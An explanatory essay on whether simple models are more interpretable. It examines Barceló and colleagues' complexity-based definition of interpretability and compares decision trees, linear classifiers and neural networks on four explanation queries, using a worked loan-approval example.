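# Complexity-based definitions of interpretability, and whether simple models are more interpretable

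## The claim that simple models are more interpretable, and what is needed to test it

In machine learning, interpretability is how well people can understand what a model predicts for which inputs, and why. A model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes the features of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns a prediction. Some models are short enough to write on an index card. Others, which people call black boxes, consist of millions of numbers, too many for anyone to read.

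Textbooks and practitioners usually call decision trees and linear models interpretable and neural networks black boxes. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a sequence of simple tests, a linear model adds up weighted features, and a neural network passes the features through layers of intermediate calculation. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, quotes a standard statistics textbook's suggestion that trees appeal to medical scientists because they resemble the way a doctor thinks. The belief that some types of model are more interpretable affects what institutions build. The credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a linear method, and gives interpretability as a reason. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) urges people who make such decisions to use inherently interpretable models, which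 are restricted in form so that people can follow them.

The meaning of the claim is less clear. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that many papers called a model interpretable without saying what the word meant. He considered whether everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, but concluded that the term was ill-defined.

A linear model can become too large for a person to follow, even though each step is only a multiplication and an addition. Lipton's earlier KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, describes a hypothetical logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of features. If the model had only a handful, a doctor could tell the patient that sugar intake and body mass raised the score and that exercise lowered it slightly. If it had a million, with the evidence spread thinly across all of them, as can happen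 with genomic data, naming the few largest contributions would leave out most of what produced the prediction.

A linear model's features can also make it hard to interpret. To match the accuracy of a neural network, it often needs features that people have heavily engineered by rescaling, combining or compressing the raw data. Its weights then apply to quantities with no everyday meaning, while the network may use raw inputs that a person would recognise. Even when the features are easy to understand, their weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Trees can be hard to interpret too, because an accurate one may have more branches than anyone will read. Lipton therefore held that a large linear model or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact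 neural network.

He accepted that the popular ranking holds on at least one reading. If transparency refers to the training procedure, linear models are clearly more transparent, because one can prove that their training converges to a unique solution, and he knew of no such guarantee for deep networks. He objected to people making the claim without choosing a reading.

Räz accepts the point about large inputs but denies that it counts against linear models in particular, because every family of models becomes harder to understand as the number of features grows. He argues that the instability of the weights affects how well a model represents the world, not whether people understand the function it computes. Both replies seem right, but they weaken the original claim. If understanding declines with size in every family, "trees are more interpretable than networks" has to be a claim about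 how the families compare as their models grow, since it cannot hold for every tree and every network. The idea of degrees of understanding does not by itself provide a scale for that comparison.

Trees and linear models seem to be simple in different ways. According to Räz, people understand a linear model through the form of its equation. The same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so they can infer the model's overall behaviour from its behaviour in one region. They understand a tree from the top down, by seeing how its tests divide the possible inputs into regions, but they can't infer what it does in one region from what it does in another. Räz adds that only small trees count as simple, since a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite set of data perfectly.

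Computational complexity theory compares problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed counting one family of models as more interpretable than another if certain questions about its models' predictions are computationally easier to answer. They acknowledge that this may not be the right notion of interpretability, and present their work as a check on whether a formal ranking agrees with the informal one. Following the check requires exact descriptions of the models and some terms for computational difficulty.

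### The three families, and one lending rule

Barceló and colleagues consider only models with yes/no features and a yes/no output. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a model assigns a yes or a no to each. Yes/no features are also used in practice. FICO's own features, for example, include variables that record whether a quantity, such as the debt ratio, falls within a given range.

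Take a lender who records five yes/no facts about each applicant, a to e, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, and who approves the loan if

4a + 3b + 2c + d + e ≥ 6.

An applicant with only features a and c scores exactly 6 and gets the loan, while one with only a and d scores 5 and does not. The rule approves 16 of the 32 possible applicants.

This rule is a linear classifier, a model that adds up weighted features and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. In general, the weights may be negative or fractional. The technical papers call this model a "perceptron" and move the threshold to the other side of the inequality as a constant called the bias, here −6.

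A decision tree can express the same policy. It starts with one test, and each answer leads either to another test or to a final decision, called a leaf. The lender's tree has ten leaves. It tests a, then b, then c, d and e only where they can still change the decision. If a and b are both yes, the score is already 7 and the remaining facts are irrelevant; if both are no, the score cannot exceed 4.

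| Answers on the path | Decision | Applicants covered, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| a yes, b yes | approve | 8 |
| a yes, b no, c yes | approve | 4 |
| a yes, b no, c no, d yes, e yes | approve | 1 |
| a yes, b no, c no, d yes, e no | refuse | 1 |
| a yes, b no, c no, d no | refuse | 2 |
| a no, b yes, c yes, d yes | approve | 2 |
| a no, b yes, c yes, d no, e yes | approve | 1 |
| a no, b yes, c yes, d no, e no | refuse | 1 |
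| a no, b yes, c no | refuse | 4 |
| a no, b no | refuse | 8 |

Two of the paths reach a test of e at a point where the loan depends on e alone. A decision tree must include that test twice, while a decision diagram can merge the branches so that both paths lead to one shared test. The relevant diagrams here are "free", meaning that no path tests the same feature twice. A decision tree is a free diagram whose branches never merge, so an algorithm that works for free diagrams also works for decision trees.

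The remaining family is neural networks, specifically trained feed-forward networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a bias, and applies max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. A final unit compares its total with zero to output yes or no. A network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier.

The layers in between greatly expand what the network can express. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which is the logical "not". A unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only if x and y are both 1, which is "and". These two can be combined to build "or", and so any logical formula. Barceló and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly translate even logical circuits, which may use an intermediate result many times, into neural networks. A neural network's weights can therefore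 encode an arbitrary logical puzzle.

The computation required depends on a model's size, so each family needs a measure of size. For trees and diagrams, Barceló and colleagues count edges, the lines that connect a test to the next test or to a leaf. The lender's tree has 18 edges, and merging the duplicate test reduces that to 16. For linear classifiers and neural networks, they count the binary digits needed to write all the weights and biases. The lender's five weights and threshold take about a dozen digits.

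When a model's size is measured in digits, a small model can contain very large weights. A weight of one million takes only twenty binary digits, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out, sixty are enough for a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the value of the weights may therefore be impractically slow even when the model is small. A decision tree, on the other hand, can be large while each prediction takes little work. A tree that always makes twenty tests before deciding has over a million leaves, but each applicant goes through only twenty tests.

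### How complexity theory grades a question

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by the number of steps it takes on the worst input of each size. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes/no problems that are tractable in this sense. One example is deciding, from a list of which candidates can do which jobs, whether every candidate can have a different suitable job. At n = 60, n² is 3,600, while an exponential function such as 2ⁿ is about a billion billion.

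NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is scheduling the sessions of a conference. Finding a timetable that meets every constraint may take a very long search, but checking a proposed timetable is quick. The general form is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of values to the yes/no variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer can find the answer in polynomial time without being given any evidence.

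For problems in coNP, a "no" answer has checkable evidence. One such problem is whether every assignment makes a formula true. A single failing assignment proves that the answer is "no". As far as anyone knows, confirming a "yes" may require something like checking all 2ⁿ assignments.

Now suppose that the conference organisers must allocate rooms today, that speakers may cancel later, and that the problem is to decide whether any allocation works whichever speakers cancel. Checking a proposed allocation means considering every possible set of cancellations. Problems of this form, which ask whether some choice works for every possible response, make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. The first level is NP, and higher levels add further rounds of choice and response. Barceló and colleagues describe the second level as NP with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that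 answers any NP question in one step. Here it would determine whether some set of cancellations makes the proposed allocation fail.

The last class, #P (pronounced "sharp P"), consists of problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly, such as counting the timetables that meet all the constraints. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because once you have the count, you know whether it is zero. It can also be much harder. Finding one complete pairing of candidates with jobs is in P, but Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the pairings is as hard as any problem in #P. Seinosuke Toda later proved that a computer given instant answers to counting questions could solve everything in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues therefore place #P above the second level, but they caution that comparing counting problems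 with yes/no problems takes a technical adjustment.

A problem that seems difficult may have a fast algorithm nobody has found yet, so researchers usually show difficulty with a reduction, a fast procedure that translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If satisfiability reduces to some problem Y, a fast algorithm for Y would give a fast algorithm for satisfiability too. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it is also a member. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved satisfiability NP-complete in the early 1970s, and Richard Karp soon listed 21 NP-complete problems. A fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

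If the lender replaces the five-feature rule with a neural network, deciding whether the network would approve at least one possible applicant is NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard because satisfiability reduces to it: one can turn any logical formula into an equivalent network using the "not" and "and" units above, and that network approves some applicant exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. The problem is in NP because one can verify a yes answer by running the network on an approved applicant.

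Checking whether a linear classifier would approve any applicant takes one pass through the weights. One sets every feature with a positive weight to yes and the rest to no, then checks whether the total reaches the threshold. For a decision diagram, one looks for a path from the first test to a leaf marked "approve". Any such path describes a possible applicant, because no feature has conflicting answers along it.

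The difference between one pass and an NP-complete search is real only if P and NP are different classes. Theorists believe that they are, that NP differs from coNP, and that each level of the polynomial hierarchy contains problems beyond the level below, but none of this has been proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence as largely the long failure to find a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, together with the strange consequences such an algorithm would have. If P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P, and any ranking of models that relied on gaps between its levels would fail. Few theorists worry about this. A more practical limit is that hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but don't establish whether questions about a particular network, such as one used by a bank, are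 hard to answer.

The lender's policy takes one line to write as a sum and ten as a tree, and most people would call both forms simple. Does a simple form mean that any question about a model can be answered with little computation? And does either a simple form or little computation mean that people understand the model? KDnuggets' diabetes classifier is a reason to doubt that people understand a model just because it is quick to compute, since a computer can process a million weights in a moment but no doctor will ever work through them.

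## Defining interpretability by the cost of answering explanation queries

Under the lender's rule, an applicant who has only features a and d scores 5, one point too few to be approved. That applicant may want to know what to change, or which facts settled the decision. An explanation query is a question of this kind, stated precisely enough to be a computational problem. Barceló and colleagues study four such queries. All four are local, because they concern a single application, and post-hoc, because they are about a model that is already trained.

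### Four questions about a loan decision

A model M takes an applicant's complete list of yes/no answers, x, and returns a decision, M(x). A partial application leaves some answers blank, and each way of filling in the blanks is a completion. A partial application whose answers all match x is a sufficient reason for M(x) if M gives every completion the same decision as x.

| Query | What an applicant might ask | Input | Output |
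|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | What is the least I would have to change to get the other decision? | M, x and a number k | Yes, if some y differs from x in at most k features and M(y) ≠ M(x) |
| Minimum sufficient reason | What is the shortest list of my answers that settled it? | M, x and a number k | Yes, if some sufficient reason for M(x) fixes at most k features |
| Check sufficient reason | Did these particular answers settle it, whatever I put elsewhere? | M, x and a partial application | Yes, if the partial application is a sufficient reason for M(x) |
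| Completion count | Given what I have filled in so far, how many ways of finishing the form lead to a loan? | M and a partial application | The number of completions that M approves |

For the refused applicant, the minimum change is 1, since adding e lifts the score to 6. The query is a yes-or-no question, whether k changes are enough, so that classes such as NP apply to it. This makes little practical difference, because trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on finds the smallest number after at most n questions. At k = n, the query is whether the model ever gives the opposite decision. For a refused applicant, this is whether the model approves anybody at all, which is NP-complete for neural networks.

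The applicant's "no" to b, c and e is a sufficient reason for the refusal, because a and d together contribute at most 5 points. No shorter reason exists. The five weights add up to 11, so a reason for refusal must rule out at least 6 points, and the three missing features are worth 3, 2 and 1, so all three are needed. Barceló and colleagues give the example of a journal that rejects papers automatically. A paper with more than ten pages and type smaller than 11 points is rejected whatever else it contains.

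A complete application is always a sufficient reason for its own decision, but a useless one, so the query asks for a short reason. "Short" can mean that the reason has the fewest possible features, or only that none of its features can be dropped. For an applicant who has all five features, the answers to a and b are enough for approval, as are the answers to a and c, or to a, d and e. None of the answers in the last set can be dropped, yet it is not the smallest set. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) reserves the term "abductive explanation" for sufficient sets from which nothing can be dropped, whether or not they have the fewest features. One can find such a set by starting with the whole application and dropping one feature at a time, restoring it if the remaining answers are not sufficient. Dropping b and then c leaves a, d and e, and the procedure stops without finding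 the shorter reasons. It needs only one check query per feature, whereas finding the fewest features may mean searching through many sets.

For the completion count, suppose an applicant has answered yes to a and no to b. Three answers remain, so there are eight completions, and the lender approves five of them. If the remaining answers were independent fair coin tosses, the chance of approval would be 5/8. Real applicants' features are rarely like that, so the count is not a forecast. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) instead uses the share of completions that keep a given applicant's present decision. For an approved applicant, this share is the count divided by the total number of completions. For a refused applicant, it is one minus that fraction, so the share is no harder to compute than the count.

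If a computer can run the models in polynomial time, the definition of each query limits how hard it can be. Minimum change is in NP, because a single applicant y who is within k changes and gets the other decision proves a "yes". Checking a sufficient reason is in coNP, because one completion with the other decision proves a "no". The minimum sufficient reason query is whether some set of answers guarantees the decision however the rest are filled in. This puts it in Σ₂ᵖ, and it has the same form as the conference organisers' search for a room allocation that survives any cancellations. Completion count is in #P, because it counts solutions that a computer can check quickly. The form of a model family can make a query easier than its limit, but according to Barceló and colleagues, neural networks reach the limit on all four.

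### The definition

For a query Q and a family of models C, let Q(C) be the problem of answering Q about models in C. The model is part of the input. An algorithm for Q(C) therefore has to work for every model in the family, and the time it may take grows with the size of the written-out model. Barceló and colleagues define a family C₁ as strictly more c-interpretable than a family C₂, for the query Q, if three conditions hold:

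- Q(C₁) is in some complexity class K₁;
- Q(C₂) is hard for some complexity class K₂;
- K₁ ⊊ K₂, which means that K₂ contains everything in K₁ and something more.

Membership in K₁ puts an upper limit on the difficulty for C₁, and hardness for K₂ puts a lower limit on the difficulty for C₂. Without the lower limit, C₂ could be ranked as less interpretable merely because nobody had yet found a good algorithm for it. The inclusion of K₁ in K₂ must be strict because, if the two could be the same class, any family for which Q is NP-complete would count as strictly more interpretable than itself.

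The two classes could be, for example, P and NP, or NP and Σ₂ᵖ. In the second case, a model family counts as more interpretable for a query that is intractable for it, because the query is even harder for the other family. The definition is thus purely comparative. Bassan and colleagues restate the idea in absolute terms, calling a model interpretable if a computer can derive the explanation efficiently and uninterpretable if it cannot.

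The definition applies only to families of models, because it measures how the computation needed to answer a query grows as models get larger. Any single model is trivially tractable. The lender's rule, for example, has only 32 possible applicants and 243 partial applications, including blank and complete ones, so someone could work out the answer to every query once and keep the results in a table. The definition therefore does not settle whether the lender's ten-leaf tree is more interpretable than the one-line sum. It also does not conflict with Lipton's view that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a huge linear model, because he was comparing individual models.

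The definition also ranks model families on one query at a time, and the order can change with the query. Barceló and colleagues find that computing a minimum sufficient reason is easier for linear classifiers than for decision diagrams, but counting completions is harder. The definition provides no way to combine these results into an overall ranking.

Comparing model families by complexity class also doesn't measure how much easier one family's queries are to answer than another's. A gap between P and NP counts the same as a gap between P and Σ₂ᵖ. A family that needs n² steps ranks equal to one that needs n¹⁰, because both are in P, although at n = 60 the second needs about 170 trillion times as many steps.

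The rankings also depend on unproved gaps between complexity classes. If P equalled NP, every ranking based on a yes/no query would fail, but a ranking based on counting completions might still hold, because nobody has shown that P = NP would make exact counting tractable.

### Why the ranking is consistent

The definition cannot produce a circular ranking for a given query if the complexity classes are closed under reductions, meaning that any problem that reduces to a member of the class is also a member. A circular ranking, such as one that places trees above linear classifiers, linear classifiers above networks and networks above trees, would be useless. P, NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ are all closed under reductions.

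Suppose first that some family C ranked above itself. Then Q(C) would be in K₁ and also hard for a strictly larger class K₂. Every problem in K₂ would reduce to Q(C) and so, by closure, be in K₁. This contradicts the assumption that K₂ is strictly larger than K₁.

Now suppose that C₁ ranks above C₂ because K₁ ⊊ K₂, and that C₂ ranks above C₃ because K₃ ⊊ K₄. The problem Q(C₂) is hard for K₂ and belongs to K₃, so by the same reasoning K₃ contains all of K₂. Then K₁ ⊊ K₂ ⊆ K₃ ⊊ K₄, so C₁ ranks above C₃. Together, the two arguments show that the ranking is a strict partial order for any fixed query. It can leave two families unranked, either because they tie or because the query is NP-complete for one and coNP-complete for the other, and theorists believe that neither class contains the other.

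If K₁ and K₂ can be any classes closed under reductions, the definition is equivalent to a simpler one, in which C₁ ranks above C₂ exactly when Q(C₁) reduces to Q(C₂) but Q(C₂) does not reduce to Q(C₁). This condition is sufficient because we can take K₁ to be all problems that reduce to Q(C₁) and K₂ to be all problems that reduce to Q(C₂). The named classes are still useful because usually no one can prove directly that a reduction does not exist.

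### What translation between families settles

All four queries depend only on the decisions a model makes. Two models that agree on every applicant have the same minimum changes, sufficient reasons and completion counts, even if they are written differently. So if a fast procedure can rewrite every model in one family as an equivalent model in another, a query about the original model can be answered using the rewritten one. The queries are then no harder to answer for the first family than for the second.

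Linear classifiers and decision diagrams can both be translated into neural networks. A linear classifier is already a network with no hidden layers. In a decision diagram, each test can be written as a small formula that is true if the feature is present and the "yes" branch leads to approval, or if the feature is absent and the "no" branch does. Combining these formulas from the leaves up gives a logical circuit of roughly the diagram's size, which the construction by Barceló and colleagues turns into a network in polynomial time. Any explanation query is therefore at least as hard to answer for networks as for diagrams or linear classifiers. It remains to prove that the queries are strictly harder for networks.

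Part of the agreement with popular opinion is therefore automatic. Any model family that can efficiently imitate logical circuits will rank last or tie for last on every query of this kind, even if people find its models easy to read.

Trees and linear classifiers cannot always be translated quickly into each other, so translation does not settle how the two families compare. A tree with four leaves can approve exactly those applicants who have one of features a and b but not both. No linear classifier can do this, because if the weights of a and b each reach a threshold that zero does not, their sum reaches it too. Conversely, a linear classifier can approve anyone with at least 21 of 41 features. A tree for this rule needs at least 21 tests to reach any decision, so each leaf covers at most 2²⁰ of the 2⁴¹ possible applicants, and the tree needs at least 2²¹ leaves, more than two million.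 The order of the two families therefore remained open until someone analyzed the explanation queries for each.

### Comparing counts with yes/no answers

Completion count doesn't fit directly into P, NP or Σ₂ᵖ, because its answer is a number and those classes contain only yes/no problems. The technical adjustment Barceló and colleagues have in mind uses PP, a class of yes/no problems about majorities, such as whether more than half of all possible applicants would get a loan. Similarly, one can replace "how many completions lead to a yes?" with "do at least t of them?" and find the exact count by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. When three answers are blank, the count is between 0 and 8 and four such questions are enough, and in general n blank answers require n + 1 questions.

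Reductions between counting problems also tend to be looser. The number of applicants who score exactly 6 is the number who score at most 6 minus the number who score at most 5, so a reduction may use two counts and subtract one from the other. Nobody knows whether #P is closed under reductions of this kind. The proof that the ranking is consistent therefore needs a larger class than #P, made up of all the problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it had instant answers to #P questions.

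The relation between #P and Σ₂ᵖ doesn't affect the rankings, because each ranking compares two model families on the same query. For a counting query, it depends on whether the count can be computed in polynomial time for one family but is #P-hard for the other. The relation between #P and Σ₂ᵖ would matter only for comparisons between different queries. Bassan and colleagues do compare different queries within one family, but they match each question about a single prediction with its own version about the model's behaviour on all inputs.

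### Profiles of tractable queries

The idea of judging a representation by the questions it makes easy to answer is older than c-interpretability. It comes from knowledge compilation, a field in which researchers convert a logical formula once, which takes some computation, into a form that lets a computer answer many later questions quickly. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) compared more than a dozen such forms by which of eight queries a computer can answer in polynomial time. One of the queries amounts to checking a sufficient reason for approval, and another to a completion count. Free decision diagrams support six of the eight. Unless P equals NP, they do not support the seventh, which tests whether one diagram approves everyone whom another approves. It was an open problem whether they support the eighth, which tests whether two diagrams always agree.

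The map's second scale, succinctness, measures how compactly each form can express the same function. Forms that make queries easy are generally larger. A plain list of all approved applicants supports all eight queries. It has 16 entries for the lender's rule, but would have about 550 billion for a rule with 40 features that approves half of all possible applicants. Darwiche and Marquis advise system designers to decide which operations an application needs and then choose the most succinct form that supports them. C-interpretability has no counterpart to the succinctness scale.

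They also distinguish forms that people can read and write with some ease from forms meant for a computer to query, and they remark that the most powerful of the latter are unsuitable for people to interpret directly. Conjunctive normal form, a list of conditions that must all hold, is one of their examples of a popular form for human use, yet it supports only two of the eight queries. So the field that developed this measure of tractability did not treat it as a measure of human understanding, and had examples of forms that did well on one and poorly on the other.

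Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, applied the method to machine learning. They define the computational intelligibility of a family of models as the set of queries, from a chosen list of nine, that a computer can answer for that family in polynomial time. Three of the queries are requests for explanations, such as finding the most similar applicants who would get the other decision. The other six test whether a model behaves as its users expect, for instance that it never rejects a successful applicant because their income has risen. Decision trees support all nine queries. Unless P equals NP, none of the other six families they examined, which include neural networks, random forests and lists of if-then rules, supports any of them.

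A profile of this kind covers many queries at once and gives a natural ordering, in which one family ranks above another if it supports every query the other does and at least one more. However, it is coarser than c-interpretability because it records only whether each query is tractable. For example, finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision trees and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks, so trees rank higher on this query under c-interpretability, but a profile would mark it as unsupported for both. Audemard and colleagues list finer distinctions among the hard cases as future work.

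A score of nine to nothing also depends on which queries are on the list. The list omits minimum sufficient reason, although it includes a query with a similar name. What Audemard and colleagues call a "minimum-cardinality explanation" keeps as few of the applicant's "yes" answers as possible and sets every other answer to "no", without changing the decision. For the applicant refused with only a and d, this gives an applicant with no features, whom the lender also refuses. That explains little, since it leaves out b, c and e, the missing features that guarantee the refusal. This query is tractable for trees. If the list had also included minimum sufficient reason, trees would have supported nine queries out of ten. Audemard and colleagues also left out five queries from their earlier work because, with yes/no outputs, most of them become trivial or equivalent to others on the list. Including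 them would have changed the count without adding much information.

The map also leaves out linear classifiers, and with them half of the popular claim, because all seven of its families can express every possible yes/no function and linear classifiers cannot. Audemard and colleagues recommend studying families with this kind of restriction next. They nevertheless conclude that their results give "some formal ground" to the intuition that decision trees are interpretable and other classifiers are not.

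### What the authors claim for the definition

Barceló and colleagues are more cautious and allow that theirs may not be "the right notion of interpretability". They point out that most definitions in the literature refer to people, and do so subjectively. They chose queries as a formal proxy because a general definition had proved elusive. They also concede that the comparisons depend on the queries one picks. A more robust definition would have to do without particular queries, and they leave that to future research. Bassan and colleagues similarly say that other forms of explanation are possible and that they do not consider theirs superior.

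Agreement with the popular ranking is evidence for the proxy only where the result could have gone the other way. Explanation queries could have been as easy to answer for neural networks as for the simpler families, but not easier, because models in the simpler families can be translated into networks. The informative tests are therefore whether the queries are strictly harder for networks, and how trees and linear classifiers compare.

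Using post-hoc queries to define interpretability is also in some tension with one common reason for wanting simple models. Rudin recommends inherently interpretable models so that nobody has to rely on an explanation computed afterwards, whereas c-interpretability ranks model families by how little computation such an explanation takes.

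## Decision trees, linear classifiers and neural networks compared

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard each of the four queries is for each of the three families. Three of the queries are strictly harder for neural networks than for either simpler family. The fourth, counting completions, is equally hard for neural networks and linear classifiers.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
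|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Completion count | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The column for diagrams also holds for decision trees, since the proof of its one hardness result uses only trees.

An example shows the reasons for the differences. An applicant who has every feature except d, or (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) in the order a to e, scores 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. This is above the threshold of 6, so the applicant gets the loan.

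### Working up from the leaves of a diagram

To find the minimum change, an algorithm makes one pass over the diagram, from the leaves up to the first test. For each leaf and test, it records the fewest answers the applicant would have to change from that point on to be refused. A leaf marked "refuse" gets 0, and a leaf marked "approve" gets infinity, because no tests remain that could lead to a refusal. At each test, the algorithm adds 1 to the number from the branch that contradicts the applicant's answer, leaves the other branch's number unchanged, and records the smaller of the two.

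On the side of the lender's tree where a is yes, if b and c are both no, the applicant's "no" to d leads to a refusal, so the test of d gets 0. The test of c gets 1 because the applicant would have to change c to reach the test of d, and the test of b gets 2 because b would have to change as well. On the side where a is no, one further change, for example to b, is enough for a refusal. The first test therefore gets the smaller of 2 and 1 + 1, which is 2, meaning the applicant would have to change two answers to lose the loan.

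A similar pass counts the completions that lead to approval. Each approval leaf gets a share of 1 and each refusal leaf a share of 0. A test of a blank feature gets the average of its two branches, and a test of a fixed feature gets the share of the branch that its answer selects. Suppose the applicant has answered only a, with "yes". From the bottom up, the tests of e, d, c and b get 1/2, 1/4, 5/8 and 13/16. Four blanks allow 16 completions, so the lender approves 13 of them.

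Both passes depend on the rule that no path tests a feature twice, since otherwise they would count applicants who cannot exist.

Checking a sufficient reason is even simpler. The algorithm deletes every branch that contradicts the fixed answers and checks whether all the leaves still reachable give the same decision. If a and b are both yes, the only reachable leaf is an approval, so these two answers are a sufficient reason for approval.

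### Sorting the features of a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, each feature contributes the same amount to the score whatever the other features are. Barceló and colleagues define a feature's importance for an approved applicant as its weight if the applicant has the feature, and minus its weight if not. For this applicant, the importances are 4 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c, 1 for e and −1 for d. d's importance is negative because gaining d would raise the score.

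To find the minimum change, one reverses the answers in order of importance, starting with the most important, until the decision changes. Reversing a lowers the score from 10 to 6, which is still enough. Reversing b as well lowers it to 3, and no other pair of changes lowers it more. In general, if the k most important changes do not reverse the decision, no k changes will.

The same order gives the minimum sufficient reason. For any partial application, the completion with the lowest score answers "no" to every blank feature with a positive weight and "yes" to every blank feature with a negative one. Fixing an answer of positive importance raises this lowest score by the size of the feature's weight, and fixing any other answer doesn't raise it. With nothing fixed, the lowest score is 0. Fixing a raises it to 4, and then fixing b as well raises it to 7, which is past the threshold. So a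 and b together are sufficient. No single feature is sufficient, because a comes first in the order and isn't enough alone. Checking a proposed reason only requires computing this lowest score. For refused applicants, the method is the same with the signs reversed.

Sorting features by importance identifies the worst completion but does not help with counting, because the count depends on how many of the 2ⁿ possible sums fall on each side of the threshold. This is the counting version of the knapsack problem, where the task is to count the sets of weighted items that fit within a knapsack's capacity. One can turn any such problem into a linear classifier by giving each item a feature with the same weight as the item and setting the threshold just above the capacity. The classifier approves exactly the sets that do not fit, so subtracting its completion count from 2ⁿ gives the number that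 do. Counting knapsack solutions is #P-complete, so counting completions for linear classifiers is too.

### Why short reasons are hard to find in a tree

Suppose an office wants to spread some news by telephone. Ana can phone Ben and Carl, and Ben can phone Dee. The office wants to tell as few people as possible, but everyone else must get a call directly from someone it told. Here it must tell two people, for example Ana and Ben. This is the dominating set problem, which is NP-complete even when, as in this office, the people can be listed so that every call goes down the list.

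Barceló and colleagues turn the problem into a question about a decision tree. The tree has one yes/no feature for each person, and the applicant has a "yes" for all of them. It tests the people from the bottom of the list upwards: Dee, Carl, Ben, Ana. If every answer is "yes", it approves. At the first "no", it stops working up the list and tests whether anyone who can phone that person has a "yes". It approves if so and refuses if not. A "no" for Dee therefore leads to a test of Ben, a "no" for Carl or Ben leads to a test of Ana, and a "no" for Ana leads to a refusal, because nobody can phone her.

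Fixing "yes" for Ana and Ben guarantees approval, because whoever is the first "no" has a caller with a fixed "yes". The same holds for any set of people who together reach everyone. If a set leaves somebody out, as Ana alone leaves out Dee, it isn't a sufficient reason. The tree will refuse if the answer is "yes" for everybody below the person left out, and "no" for that person and for everybody above who is not in the set. So the smallest sufficient reason has as many features as there are people in the smallest set of people to tell.

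The tree stays small because a chain of tests is enough to check whether at least one of several people has a "yes". It also satisfies the rule against testing a feature twice, because callers are higher on the list than the people they phone.

Checking a proposed reason takes one pass over the tree, so the query is in NP, below the Σ₂ᵖ upper bound for models in general. Choosing which features to fix is the hard part. In this tree, the value of fixing Ben's answer depends on which other answers are already fixed, whereas in a linear classifier each feature's value is the same regardless of which others are fixed.

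### Encoding puzzles in a network

The hardness results for networks all rely on a network's ability to simulate any logical circuit. A circuit may pass a result to a gate several steps later, but a network connects only neighbouring layers, so Barceló and colleagues insert units that pass a value along unchanged. They also set the weight of every connection the circuit lacks to zero.

Finding the fewest feature changes that reverse a neural network's decision is at least as hard as the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Suppose a museum wants to post guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. The problem is to decide whether k guards are enough. We can build a network with one yes-or-no feature per junction, for whether a guard is posted there, that accepts exactly the arrangements that cover every corridor. It rejects the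 input with every feature set to "no", since that posts no guards. Reversing this decision with at most k changes means covering every corridor with at most k guards.

For checking a sufficient reason, they start with the problem of whether a formula is true under every assignment. They build the network for the formula and run it on any one applicant. If the network refuses that applicant, the formula is false under some assignment. If it approves, they ask whether the empty application, with every answer blank, is a sufficient reason. It is one only if the network approves every applicant. Completion count needs no further construction, because the number of applicants the network approves is the number of assignments that make the formula true.

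The result for the minimum sufficient reason is harder to prove. Christopher Umans had shown that a problem about formulas made of alternatives is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Each alternative has several conditions, and the formula is true if all the conditions of at least one alternative hold. The problem is to decide whether some k or fewer of the conditions in the last alternative guarantee that the formula is true, whatever the values of the other variables. For example, if the formula is "(p and q) or (p and r and s)" and k = 2, the answer is no, because no two of p, r and s guarantee that the formula is true.

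Building the network directly from this formula and asking for a sufficient reason of two features can give the wrong answer. The query requires a complete application, so q must have a value, and if that value is "yes", then p and q form a sufficient reason even though q isn't in the last alternative. Barceló and colleagues prevent this by making k + 1 copies of the formula, here three, and requiring all of them to be true. The copies share p, r and s, but each has its own private version of q. A reason with at most k features can't fix a private feature in every copy, so in at least one copy the shared features must guarantee the result on their own. Private features therefore never make a shorter reason possible. The new formula is no longer a list of alternatives, but a neural network can still compute it.

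### How far the results match the popular ranking

Decision trees rank above neural networks on all four queries. Linear classifiers rank above networks on three and never rank below them. Neither of the two simpler families ranks higher overall, because linear classifiers rank higher for minimum sufficient reasons, trees rank higher for completion counts, and they tie on the other two queries.

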